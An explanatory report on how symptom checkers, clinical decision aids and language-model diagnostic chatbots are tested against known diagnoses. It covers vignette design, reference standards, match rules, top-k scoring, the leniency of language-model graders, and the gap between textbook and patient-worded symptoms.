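# Testing symptom-based diagnostic aids against known diagnoses

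## How a diagnostic aid is tested against a known diagnosis

A diagnostic aid takes a description of symptoms and returns diseases that might explain them. Members of the public use some of these tools at home, and clinicians use others at work. Researchers usually test both kinds by entering cases with a known diagnosis and counting how often the tool's answer matches it.

The best-known kind of diagnostic aid is the symptom checker, a website or app for people without medical training. It collects symptoms through checklists or typed text, lists possible illnesses and usually advises how soon to seek care. Some symptom checkers are rule-based. Their makers write the questions and branches in advance, and each answer leads to the next question until the program reaches a stored set of diseases. Others are probabilistic. Babylon, a British company, built its checker on a Bayesian network,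 which links diseases and symptoms by probabilities, so entering a fever makes some diseases more likely and others less likely. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked for Babylon, compared its system with doctors in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*.

Decision-support systems do a similar job for clinicians, who can also enter examination and blood test results. The system produces a differential list, which ranks possible diseases, and the clinician compares it with her own. The newest aids are chatbots built on language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text rather than on a catalogue of diseases. Users describe the problem in ordinary sentences.

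According to Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015), people used symptom checkers hundreds of millions of times a year. Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019), in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, reviewed 27 studies and found that younger and more highly educated people were more likely to use such services. Chatbots have since taken over some of this work. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, cite an estimate that close to 20% of health-related conversations with AI concern symptoms or a particular condition.

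### One case from start to finish

A vignette is a short written case with a diagnosis assigned in advance. In one invented example, a 52-year-old woman becomes short of breath four days after a long flight. It hurts when she breathes in, and her left calf has swollen. The assigned diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung.

The choice of cases affects the result. Every medical student learns that a long flight and a swollen calf suggest a blood clot. A vignette about a woman with the same clot who felt only tired and a little breathless would be much harder. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, object that test vignettes tend to be idealised and unambiguous, and that some describe complaints people would rarely look up, such as recurring mouth ulcers. They also object that the mix of emergencies and minor complaints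 in a test set does not match the mix among real users.

Next the researchers choose the reference diagnosis, the answer they will treat as true. A scan would settle it for a real patient, but for a written vignette someone has to decide. Kopka and Feufel found that in some studies this was one physician, in others several, and sometimes the researchers themselves. More than one answer may be defensible. Without a scan, for example, pneumonia would also explain many of this woman's symptoms. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a five-year follow-up to the best-known test of these tools, lists this ambiguity among its limitations, because a vignette usually describes a first visit, before the imaging or laboratory work that would decide between the candidates.

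Next, a tester enters the vignette into the tool. She ticks breathlessness, chest pain and a swollen leg, but the next question is about blood in the phlegm, which the vignette doesn't mention. According to Kopka and Feufel, clinicians in this position tend to rely on their own judgement, while laypeople guess or ignore the question. A clinician who knows that the case is a clot might well tick yes, giving the tool information that isn't in the vignette. Kopka and Feufel recommend at least two testers who follow a written protocol and choose "not sure" whenever the vignette lacks the information.

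The tool now lists pneumonia, venous thromboembolism, pleurisy, pulmonary embolism and heart attack. To record results, the tester has to decide how many entries to keep and what to write down if a tool returns nothing. With a chatbot, she also has to decide how many times to run the case, because the same words can produce a different list an hour later.

Whether the list contains the right answer depends on the match rule, which determines whether a listed disease counts as the reference diagnosis. A strict rule accepts only pulmonary embolism itself, which is fourth on the list. A lenient rule also accepts the second entry, venous thromboembolism, the umbrella term for clots that form in the veins, including those that travel to the lung.

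Finally, researchers score the tool, usually by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k diseases listed. The tool's list for this case stays the same, but it counts as a miss under both rules with k = 1, a hit under only the lenient rule with k = 3, and a hit under both with k = 5.

### The 2015 audit and its successors

Most published tests follow a procedure that a Harvard group introduced in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015). The group tested 23 free English-language symptom checkers on 45 vignettes from sources that included medical teaching material. Fifteen vignettes called for emergency care (e.g. pulmonary embolism), fifteen for an ordinary medical visit (e.g. a middle-ear infection) and fifteen for self-care alone (e.g. a viral cold). A person outside the research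 team entered the vignettes into the tools. The tools listed the correct disease first in 34% of evaluations, among the first three in 51% and among the first 20 in 58%.

An "evaluation" here is one tool tested on one vignette, and the percentages are averages over all these pairings. KFF Health News, in *The App Will See You Now*, reported that half the sites had the right diagnosis in their top three, which wrongly suggests that half the tools were good and half were not. Comstock, in a news report on the audit (*BMJ*), counted 11 tools that offered both diagnosis and urgency advice, eight that offered only diagnosis and four that offered only urgency advice. The 19 diagnosing tools and 45 vignettes make 855 pairings, but Semigran and colleagues scored 770, presumably because some tools could not take some cases. If the missing cases were harder than the rest, 34% overstates the tools'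 accuracy a little.

The Harvard group then gave the same 45 vignettes to 234 physicians through Human Dx, an online platform for solving cases. The physicians listed the correct disease first 72.1% of the time, against 34% for the symptom checkers, and included it in their top three 84.3% of the time, against 51.2%. Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine* reported that doctors were right more than twice as often, which is true for the first diagnosis listed but not for the top three. The physicians' lead was larger for severe and uncommon conditions than for mild and common ones.

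The physicians and the symptom checkers were not tested under quite the same conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *In face-off, human doctors more accurate than symptom checker apps* reports that the physicians received the patient's history without any examination or test results, which brought them closer to the position of a symptom checker. Healio (2016) noted that 52% of them were still residents or fellows, so a more senior group might have done better. But the physicians could read a case as a whole, while the checkers got only what a tester could fit into their menus and text boxes. Doctors also first learn diagnosis from teaching cases. The symptom checkers' scores came from the earlier audit, not a new run of the tools. These differences are unlikely to account for the whole gap of 38 percentage points, but they make its exact size hard to interpret.

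Later researchers copied the procedure and sometimes the cases. In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) had a non-clinical researcher run a standardised set of 50 vignettes through each symptom checker. Other groups reused the 2015 vignettes, which lets readers compare tools across years but also carries forward the original set's faults. For *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, researchers checked the 45 vignettes for cases with a single distinct diagnosis and had to exclude three, for which the correct answer is not obvious. Some groups have built new sets instead. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* introduced 400 peer-reviewed vignettes, all of which are online for others to use.

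*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering 48 symptom checkers. On average, the tools listed the correct disease first in 19% to 37.9% of cases, depending on the study, and among their top three in 33% to 58%. These ranges exclude one study, based on the emergency records of 168 people with HIV or hepatitis C, because it reported no overall average. The tools in that study scored between 3% and 16.4%.

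Eight of the ten studies in the review included WebMD. Its first-place accuracy ranged from 3% on the hepatitis C records to 53% on a set of Australian vignettes, with 36% on the Harvard vignettes and 21% on 200 primary-care vignettes. The tests took place in different years with different testers, and WebMD may itself have changed in between, so the variation can't be attributed to the cases alone. Still, any one of these results would be a poor guide to the others. Accuracy varied about as widely between tools, from 5% to 50% on the one set of cases in the 2015 audit. Wallace and colleagues also rated six of the ten studies at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

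These figures are now out of date. Breda and colleagues, at Google, cite a 2023 test in which the chatbot ChatGPT-4 listed the correct disease among its first five guesses for more than 80% of 52 vignettes with common complaints. The tools of 2015 had reached 58% with twenty guesses. The two tests used different cases, so the gap between the scores is not an exact measure of improvement, but the best current tools pass this kind of test and the older ones did not. Researchers still disagree about what a pass shows. When real users described their own symptoms, the system that Breda and colleagues built on Google's Gemini language model had a top-5 accuracy of between 73% and 78%. Kopka and Feufel treat a good vignette score as a preclinical result, comparable to the laboratory work that comes before a drug trial. They want developers to follow it with studies in which laypeople make decisions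 with the tool, and then with clinical trials in patients.

### Diagnosis and triage

Many symptom checkers offer both a diagnosis, which names the disease, and triage, which is advice on how urgently to seek care and where. A study may score either or both. Ateev Mehrotra, the senior author of the 2015 audit, illustrated the difference in Medical Xpress with the example of a person who has fever, headache, a stiff neck and confusion. He said that such a person does not much need to know whether it is meningitis or encephalitis, but does need to get to an emergency room quickly. In the invented case above, a tool that put pneumonia first and sent the woman straight to hospital would fail on diagnosis at k = 1 but succeed on triage.

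In the 2015 audit, the four tools with the most accurate diagnoses (Isabel, iTriage, Mayo Clinic and Symcat) were not among the best at triage, where Healthychildren.org, Steps2Care and Symptify led. The 15 tools that gave urgency advice erred towards caution. Their advice was appropriate in 80% of evaluations for emergencies, 55% for cases that needed an ordinary visit, 33% for cases that needed no visit, and 57% overall.

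Triage scores also need to be read differently from diagnosis scores. The audit allowed only three answers, each correct for a third of the vignettes, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored about 33%. The weakest tool scored 33%. A program could not do as well by always giving the same diagnosis, because there are hundreds of possible diagnoses. Triage errors can also be either needless alarm or false reassurance, which do different kinds of harm. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, which tested one tool on real cases that health services had originally triaged wrongly, therefore reports separate scores for accuracy (91%) and safety (94%).

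From here on, this report covers diagnosis rather than triage. A clinician using decision support wants the list of diseases, since she can judge urgency herself. People ask chatbots what they have as well as where to go, and a wrong list can make bad advice more convincing. There is still a reasonable case that triage matters most. Wallace and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to expect a symptom checker to diagnose conditions that doctors confirm only with blood tests or scans, and Kopka and Feufel built their framework around triage because they consider it the most useful output for laypeople.

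## What makes a diagnosis known, and what counts as matching it

In an invented case, such as the woman with the blood clot, the diagnosis is known because whoever wrote the case chose it. A real patient's diagnosis comes from a doctor, a scan, a hospital form or the patient's own memory, and any of these can be wrong. A tool that disagrees with the reference diagnosis is scored as wrong, even if it was right.

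### The author's answer and the panel's answer

For a vignette, the reference diagnosis is usually the disease the author had in mind. In a sense it can't be wrong, since a fictional patient can't turn out to have had something else. But knowing the diagnosis affects which details the author includes. An author writing about pulmonary embolism puts in the long flight and the swollen calf, and leaves out last week's cold and the sore shoulder, which have nothing to do with a clot. A doctor has to work in the opposite direction, from the whole untidy story to the disease. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, object that vignettes tend to reflect the investigators' own ideas of an illness, whereas real cases are less clear-cut and often fit no diagnostic category.

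One way to check a vignette's diagnosis is to ask other doctors to diagnose it without seeing the answer. Some groups do this while building their test set, as in *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, where a separate panel classified each vignette on first reading. El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, did it to find out how much the answers depend on who gives them. Doctors affiliated with the Royal College of General Practitioners, the British professional body for GPs, had written 139 vignettes and listed three acceptable diagnoses for each, in order of likelihood. Three other GPs then read the vignettes without the answers and wrote down up to three diagnoses for each.

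The three GPs put the college's preferred diagnosis first in 72, 81 and 74 of the 139 cases, a little more than half. In about 80% of cases they had it somewhere on their list. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance alone would give, was 0.35 for the first diagnosis and 0.29 for any position on the list. The researchers rated both as only fair. The GPs had not necessarily made mistakes. El-Osta and colleagues point out that a GP weighs several possibilities and then investigates, so a short description may support a range of answers.

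The researchers then scored one symptom checker, Healthily, against the college's diagnoses, the independent GPs' diagnoses, and a consolidated list that put the most frequently named diagnoses first. Healthily's first suggestion was among the accepted diagnoses in 37.4% of runs by the college's list, 36.9% by the GPs' list and 41.2% by the consolidated list. When its first suggestion also had to be the first diagnosis on the list, the figures were 26.1%, 20.7% and 24.3%. The same output therefore scored between 21% and 41%, and most of that spread came from the match rule rather than the choice of doctors.

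El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for benchmarking symptom checkers. Their diagnosis scores support a milder conclusion, because changing the panel moved them by only four or five points. The effect might have been larger with a better tool, since Healthily gave no diagnosis in a quarter of runs and no panel could change the score for those. The article's text also describes a rise from 43.3% to 61.9% as a gain in diagnostic accuracy, but its tables show that these are triage results. Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers*, a summary for general readers, mentions a significant improvement without distinguishing diagnosis from triage.

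### Hospital records

A diagnosis in a hospital record comes from a doctor who examined a real patient, but it can still be a difficult standard to use. Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, called defining the correct diagnosis the greatest challenge of their study. At the emergency department of Rhode Island Hospital, 40 patients described their symptoms to Ada, a widely used symptom checker, before seeing a doctor. The researchers later compared Ada's suggestions with the diagnoses in the hospital record. Seven cases had missing data, and 11 of the other 33 ended with a symptom, such as "chest pain" or "dizziness", instead of a disease. Emergency doctors often only rule out dangerous conditions and leave the rest to the patient's own physician. Many records also listed more than one diagnosis. The average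 was 2.5 and the maximum was six.

The researchers counted a suggestion as correct if it matched any one of the recorded diagnoses. They kept two patients with back pain, and six with chest pain whom the hospital had tested for a heart attack. For those six, they counted "heart attack" as correct even when the test was negative. They dropped three patients with unexplained abdominal pain or dizziness, which left 30 cases. Three emergency physicians also diagnosed the cases from the symptoms that patients had entered into Ada, without seeing Ada's list or the hospital's diagnosis. Each physician named up to three diseases per case, compared with Ada's five.

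| 30 emergency cases | First diagnosis matched | One of the first three matched | One of the first five matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 (30%) | 19 (63%) | 21 (70%) |
| Physician 1 | 12 (40%) | 21 (70%) | not asked |
| Physician 2 | 17 (57%) | 21 (70%) | not asked |
| Physician 3 | 13 (43%) | 20 (67%) | not asked |

All three physicians beat Ada on the first diagnosis, although only physician 2's lead was statistically significant. Over three diagnoses, their scores were similar to Ada's. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval around Ada's 70% ran from 54% to 86%. The rules also made matching easier for both Ada and the physicians, since matching any of two or three diagnoses is easier than matching one, and in a fifth of the cases a disease that the hospital had only suspected was accepted. Fraser and colleagues found that Ada's first three suggestions covered 41% of all the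 recorded diagnoses and the physicians' lists covered 46%. One of the three physicians also settled unclear hospital diagnoses, more than six months after reviewing Ada's data, so part of the reference standard came from someone being tested.

Recorded diagnoses can also depend on information that was not available at admission. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission to hospital and had a language model check whether the information available at admission supported each recorded diagnosis. It directly supported 32.7% of the 242,729 diagnoses and indirectly supported another 37.0%. For the remaining 30.4%, nothing available at admission could have led to the diagnosis, for instance because a bacterial culture came back later or the decisive scan was at another hospital. The records included vital signs, heart tracings and radiology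 reports. A symptom checker has little or none of this information, so the share of diagnoses it could not reach is probably larger.

Hindsight makes a test based on vignettes too easy, because the descriptions already favour the correct diagnosis. It can also make a test too hard if it uses patient records, because the recorded diagnosis depends on facts that nobody had when the patient arrived.

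### Interviews, tests and patients' own reports

Some conditions, such as depression and anxiety disorders, have no scan or blood test, so the reference diagnosis usually comes from a specialist who interviews the patient. Fraser and colleagues describe a study in which 49 people used Ada before they saw a psychotherapist. Ada's first suggestion matched one of the therapist's diagnoses in 51% of cases, and one of its first five did so in 69%. Agreement between raters varied widely with the condition. A second specialist would have to interview the same people independently to establish whether a mismatch was Ada's error or the therapist's.

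Laboratory evidence is firmer, but the patients who have it are not typical. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) used 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These diagnostic puzzles end with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology, so there is little doubt about the answer. But a leading hospital found the cases interesting enough to publish, and the history given to the model ran to about 1,000 words and sometimes included test results. A good score on them is therefore little evidence of how well a diagnostic aid handles common complaints such as sore throats.

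A test result can also be accurate without explaining the patient's symptoms. A genetic test may show that a tired man carries two copies of the gene variant behind most hereditary haemochromatosis, a disease in which the body stores too much iron. Many people with that result never fall ill, and his tiredness may have another cause. If it does, a study that used the genetic result as its reference diagnosis would count a tool as wrong for naming that cause.

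The easiest way to learn a diagnosis is to ask the patient. Breda and colleagues tested a system that real users consulted about their own symptoms, and asked participants what diagnosis a healthcare provider had given them. They acknowledge that such reports are second or third hand, and that some may be outdated, mistaken or misremembered. They filtered out unusable replies such as "yes, I was diagnosed", and had clinicians rate how well each conversation supported the reported disease. One participant opened with the single word "Fatigue" and reported Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune thyroid disorder, but the clinicians judged that the conversation had not yielded enough information to support it.

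### Cases that symptoms cannot solve

The participant may well have had Hashimoto's disease. Fatigue is one of its symptoms, but it is also a symptom of anaemia, depression, poor sleep and dozens of other things, and it takes a blood test to tell them apart. A tool could have reached the diagnosis from that conversation only by luck.

Such cases limit the score an aid can reach, and that limit is hard to determine. In the Rhode Island study, neither Ada nor any of the three physicians matched the hospital's diagnosis in 8 of the 30 cases, which Fraser and colleagues attribute partly to the missing examinations and test results. Ada matched 21 cases, which is 70% of the total but nearly all of the 22 that anyone matched. The true limit may be a little higher than 22, since the physicians could not ask their own questions and had only the information Ada had collected.

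Researchers can remove the unsolvable cases, as one group did with three of the Harvard vignettes. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also makes the test set less like real life. Breda and colleagues filtered out conversations that their software classified as impossible to assess, so their results don't cover the least informative ones. If researchers keep the hard cases, they need to compare the tool with clinicians who saw the same information, so that readers can tell whether the tool or the case description is at fault.

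### Following everyone and deciding later

All the studies of real patients described so far left out people who never consulted anyone. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues consider this a basic flaw, because symptom checkers are meant for people at home who are deciding whether to see a doctor. They found nine studies in earlier reviews that used real people and were not restricted to one kind of complaint. Seven of them had recruited participants in healthcare facilities and taken the reference diagnoses from patient records.

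Their alternative is what they call a delayed-type reference standard. Researchers recruit people in advance and ask them to record every episode of symptoms over a set period, including those for which they don't seek care. After someone uses a symptom checker, the researchers follow up by phone or other means to ask how the symptoms developed and what treatment the person received. They also obtain any discharge letters. A panel of clinicians then reviews the information, settles on a diagnosis and decides what care would have been appropriate.

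Suppose three people ask a symptom checker about a tight chest. One goes to hospital, where a scan finds a clot. Another stays at home and feels fine after four days. The third stays at home because the tool suggested a pulled muscle, and collapses a week later in another city. A study at the local hospital would include only the first person. With the delayed standard, the panel would review all three cases, including the one the tool misdiagnosed.

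The panel would also make errors. Its members could disagree, as the GPs did over the 139 vignettes, and the tool's suggestions might sway them unless the researchers kept those hidden. Many minor complaints also clear up before anyone can diagnose them, though Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues argue that these don't need a precise diagnosis. The larger obstacle is cost, because serious illness is rare among people at home and a study would have to follow a great many of them to see enough cases. The two studies in their survey that did recruit from the general population checked only some of their participants, by questionnaire or a nurse's phone call. The delayed standard is still a proposal, but it is the only source of reference diagnoses discussed here that covers the people symptom checkers are meant for.

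### Which answers agree with the diagnosis

Even when the diagnosis is certain, evaluators must decide which answers match it. Any sensible rule will accept a synonym, such as "blood clot in the lung" for pulmonary embolism. It is less clear whether to accept a broader category, such as venous thromboembolism, or a clinically plausible alternative, such as pneumonia.

To decide whether a broader diagnosis counts as a match, some researchers convert every diagnosis to a code in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and treat two diagnoses as matching if their codes are the same. Li and colleagues found that this reduced 13,172 different diagnosis titles to 2,152 categories, one of which, for fractures of the wrist and hand, included 210 distinct diagnoses. The codes no longer showed which bone had broken, on which side, or whether the pieces had shifted. Those details hardly matter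 to someone wondering whether to have a sore wrist X-rayed, but they would matter a great deal to a surgeon.

Others use a graded scale. The specialists in McDuff and colleagues' study gave a list five points if it included the correct diagnosis, four if it included something very close, three if it included something closely related that might have helped, two if it included something related but unlikely to help, and one if it included nothing related.

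*Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* (Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly how much the matching rule matters, because it applied a strict and a lenient rule to the same answers. The trial had 450 patients at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany use both tools in random order, and analysed 437 of them. Six emergency physicians, who did not know the patient's other details, compared each suggestion with the patient's discharge diagnosis and classed it as identical, plausible or different.

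| 437 emergency patients | Ada | Symptoma |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion identical | 14% | 4% |
| First suggestion identical or plausible | 58% | 38% |
| Identical diagnosis among the first five | 27% | 13% |
| Identical or plausible diagnosis among the first five | 75% | 64% |

Ada is ahead on every line, but the size of its lead varies. Under the strict rule, Ada's first suggestion was right in 59 patients, more than three times as many as Symptoma's 16. Under the lenient rule, it was right in 253, about one and a half times Symptoma's 164. A report could truthfully say that Ada's first suggestion was right in 14% or 58% of emergency patients, depending on the rule.

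Part of the reason for the gap is that many discharge diagnoses weren't diseases. For 32% of patients, the hospital had recorded only a symptom or the exclusion of a disease, and the most common entry was chest pain. A tool that lists diseases can hardly match "chest pain" exactly, though many diseases of the heart, lungs or stomach would be plausible answers. Ada's first suggestion was identical for 17% of the 265 patients with a confirmed diagnosis, and identical or plausible for 52%. Subtracting these patients from the totals gives about 8% and about 67% for the other 172. Ada therefore did better under the lenient rule when the hospital had not confirmed a disease. The same was true of Symptoma, with 30% for the confirmed cases and about 49% for the rest.

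The figures for confirmed diagnoses are the fairer ones to quote, though 17% and 52% are still a long way apart. (Those for the first five suggestions in this group contain an error, at least for Symptoma. The published table gives it an identical answer in 32% of the 265 patients, which would be about 85 people, when the whole trial had only 55.)

The physicians' task was also difficult because they saw only the suggestions and the discharge diagnosis. They had to decide, for example, whether pneumonia was a plausible answer for a patient with a clot without knowing the patient's complaints. Although all six practised on the same 15 patients beforehand, the two who rated each patient agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 for Ada's suggestions and 0.45 for Symptoma's, and settled their differences by discussion. Other raters would probably have produced somewhat different percentages.

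Fraser and colleagues' physicians, who did see the symptoms, were also fairly lenient. They rated 69% of Ada's 130 suggestions as reasonable or very reasonable, although only 24% of the suggestions matched a diagnosis in the hospital record. A reasonable suggestion that turns out to be wrong can help a clinician who wants to know what else to consider. It is riskier for a member of the public, because a list of plausible diseases can omit the dangerous one. Knitza and colleagues found that Ada failed to suggest potentially life-threatening diagnoses in 13% of patients, and Symptoma in 14%.

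### Language models as graders

Checking matches by hand is slow. Clinicians spent more than 250 hours evaluating 517 conversations for Breda and colleagues. Many researchers now use a language model to check whether the tool's answer matches the reference diagnosis. In 2023, McDuff and colleagues gave a medically trained model a one-line prompt for each disease on the list, with a yes-or-no question about whether the predicted diagnosis was correct.

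When a language model grades the diagnoses, its prompt is the match rule, and the prompt often doesn't cover difficult cases. In *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), the grader's instructions define a correct diagnosis as "identical or clinically equivalent" and an incorrect one as "wrong or unrelated". If a patient has a pulmonary embolism and the answer is venous thromboembolism, the broader category, neither definition fits. The grader still has to mark the answer correct or incorrect, and a reader can't tell from the final score how it was marked.

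To validate a grader, researchers have clinicians judge a sample of the same answers and compare the verdicts. Agreement is sometimes very high. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), the grader agreed with the human consensus on every diagnosis in the sample. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 cases by hand, and in 94 of them they counted the same number of matches as their grader. For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked several graders, including one that located a diagnosis within a list, and found that at least 95% of each grader's positive verdicts were right. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models agreed with the original expert panels more closely than other human scorers did, although those scorers had re-marked only 30 cases.

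Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, got a less reassuring result. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 diagnoses, half of which the grader had accepted and half of which it had rejected. They agreed with the grader in 80.7% of their ratings (kappa 0.72), nearly as often as they agreed with each other (84.6%, kappa 0.75). But they confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the grader had accepted, while it had rarely rejected a valid one, so almost all its errors were lenient. The grader saw only the harder answers, those that a simpler automatic check had failed to resolve. This probably explains some of the contrast with the near-perfect results elsewhere, and it means that the study's overall accuracy figures can't simply be cut by a third.

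Breda and colleagues checked their grader, a Gemini model, against the clinicians' verdicts on the 517 conversations, and its F1 score was 0.918. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted matches that are real, with recall, the share of real matches that the grader accepts, and a perfect score is 1. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader can easily get a high F1 when most answers are correct. If two-thirds of the lists contain the diagnosis, a grader that accepts every list has an F1 of 0.80. In most of the disagreements, the model found a match and the clinicians did not. The researchers reviewed these cases and attributed many to vague diagnoses that could be judged either way, and some to mistakes by the clinicians. They decided to rely on the grader, and used it to calculate their system's top-5 accuracy of 73% to 78%.

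### What a lenient grader does to a score

Suppose that one tool has the right disease on 60 of 100 lists and a weaker one has it on 30. A grader accepts all the real matches but also a fifth of the wrong lists. The stronger tool gains 8 lists and scores 68%, and the weaker one gains 14 and scores 44%. Leniency helps the weaker tool more, because it has more wrong lists to forgive, and the gap between the tools shrinks from 30 points to 24. If validation has shown how often the grader accepts wrong lists, the correction is simple. With *f* for that share, and assuming that the grader misses no real matches:

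true accuracy = (measured accuracy − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

For the stronger tool, this gives (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.60.

A lenient grader inflates scores more on long lists when it judges each disease separately. If it accepts 2% of wrong diagnoses, it adds up to two points to a score based on the first suggestion alone. With ten suggestions, it will accept about 18% of lists that don't contain the correct diagnosis, if its errors are independent. McDuff and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The specialists found the correct diagnosis on 54% of the model's lists, and the automated grader found it on 59%. The specialists and the grader were asked slightly different questions, so leniency may not account for all of the difference.

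Overall agreement can hide a grader's leniency. *MAM-AI* (2026) compared five candidate graders with physicians on 6,853 verdicts about whether a medical answer met a criterion. The physicians had marked 77% as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would have agreed with them 77% of the time. The lenient graders' agreement fell sharply on the criteria that physicians had marked as not met, which a single overall percentage can't show.

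Some of the leniency comes from mistaking a description that fits a disease for a statement of the diagnosis. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a model did a related task, judging whether a text stated that a patient had a certain disease. A human annotator rejected 19 of its 51 positive verdicts and found no missed cases. In 15 of the 19, the model had cited only symptoms. A grader that made the same error would tend to accept pneumonia as a match for pulmonary embolism, since the two share symptoms.

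LLM graders may also favour answers from their own model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a grader from the same family as the tool can share its blind spots and inflate its score. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) lists this self-preference among the reasons to validate a grader against physicians before using it to compare models. Fang and colleagues looked for this bias and found none, as physicians agreed with their grader on 78.9% of its verdicts about its own answers and 81.0% of those about other models' answers. The concern also applies to Breda and colleagues, who used one Gemini model to grade another, but they did check their grader against clinicians on the same system's output.

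An automated grader that does well on one task won't necessarily do well on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five graders with clinicians in which even the best matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating graders separately on each criterion. Automated graders can also be too strict. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), the grader scored answers to questions about hospital records, wrongly rejecting 97 and wrongly accepting 13. In 63% of the wrong rejections, the fault was in the reference answer.

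## Textbook symptoms and patients' own words as input

A tool's score also depends on whether the symptoms entered are formal or patient-reported. Formal symptoms are in medical terms, and researchers take them from textbooks, diagnostic criteria, hospital records or a coded vocabulary. Patient-reported symptoms are in the patient's own words and include only what the patient mentions. Most accuracy figures for symptom checkers come from formal symptoms, but people who use these tools at home describe their symptoms in their own words.

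### One illness written twice

Giant cell arteritis is an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if nobody treats it. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *MTDiag*, included a case of it in a set of simulated conversations for testing chatbots. A formal description built on the findings in their case might read:

> A 74-year-old woman has a three-week history of new temporal headache with scalp tenderness, jaw claudication and visual field loss. The temporal artery is thickened and tender.

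The same woman might write:

> I've had a headache for three weeks now. I think it's my neck, because we bought new pillows and I've been sleeping badly. My sister gets migraines. My jaw gets tired when I eat, but I had a tooth out in the spring.

The most obvious difference between textbook symptoms and patients' descriptions is vocabulary. A patient may report a "tired jaw" where a doctor would write "claudication", and a tool has to recognise that they mean the same thing. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested this ability separately in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*. They took 51 complaints from vignettes, worded each in several everyday ways and entered them into three symptom checkers. A tool earned two points for recognising the meaning, one for a broader category (such as "abdominal pain" for "lower tummy pain") and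 none for a wrong symptom. The three tools earned between 53% and 68% of the possible points. The company Healthily, which makes one of the tools, paid for the study and employed the investigators, who presented it as a trial of the method, not a ranking.

The patient's version also lacks findings. It may hurt her to brush her hair, but she doesn't connect that with the headache, and she hasn't noticed that part of her vision is gone. Textbook vignettes often supply what only an examination would reveal. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of the Harvard vignettes from 2015, about a man with a swollen eyelid. The vignette includes the exact spot on the lid where a doctor found redness and tenderness, an otherwise normal examination, and the fact that he has not used any new soaps or lotions. A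 doctor asks about soap to rule out an allergic reaction, and few patients would bring it up themselves.

The pillows, the sister and the tooth take up most of the woman's message and have nothing to do with her illness. She opens with the headache and mentions the jaw last, explaining it away, although the jaw is the better clue. The order matters because, as Meczner and colleagues point out, several symptom checkers give extra weight to the chief complaint, the symptom a user enters first, and base their later questions on it. When three people each picked the chief complaint in the same 114 vignettes, all three chose the same medical concept in only 21.

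Finally, the woman has a theory that her neck is to blame. *Language models are susceptible to incorrect patient self-diagnosis in medical applications* (Ziaei and Schmidgall, 2023) tested four language models on 400 questions from US medical board exams, then repeated the questions with an added sentence in which the patient was convinced of one of the wrong answers. GPT-3.5 fell from 53% correct to 37%, PaLM from 45% to 26% and Llama 2 from 36% to 26%, but GPT-4 only from 75% to 73%. Those models are now obsolete, and the best of them was already largely unaffected by the suggestion. A real patient's theory can also do harm by leading her to leave out whatever doesn't fit it, and a model can't recover that missing information by ignoring the theory.

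### Why textbook wording helps the tool

Rule-based and probabilistic symptom checkers store a list of typical symptoms for each disease, drawn largely from the medical literature. Vignette writers usually start from the same literature, so the tool has to match its list with something close to a copy of it. A correct answer is good evidence that the tool can retrieve a stored description, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise the disease in someone with few of the typical symptoms.

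Language models have no such list, but their training text includes the textbooks and sometimes the test cases. Kopka and colleagues warn that models may have trained on published vignettes or may find the solutions by searching the web. The Harvard vignettes have been public since 2015. Chouayfati and colleagues cite evidence that leaked test items in training data inflate scores.

Some test sets are almost circular. DDXPlus, a collection of 1.3 million artificial patients, takes its cases from an automatic diagnosis system, so its links between diseases and symptoms are the ones that system already assumed. These patients make up about 95% of the cases in MTDiag. Chouayfati and colleagues use a language model trained on real chat users' messages to turn each coded symptom into something a patient might type, and can withhold some symptoms. This makes the vocabulary more realistic, but the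 artificial patient can still report only what was on the coded list.

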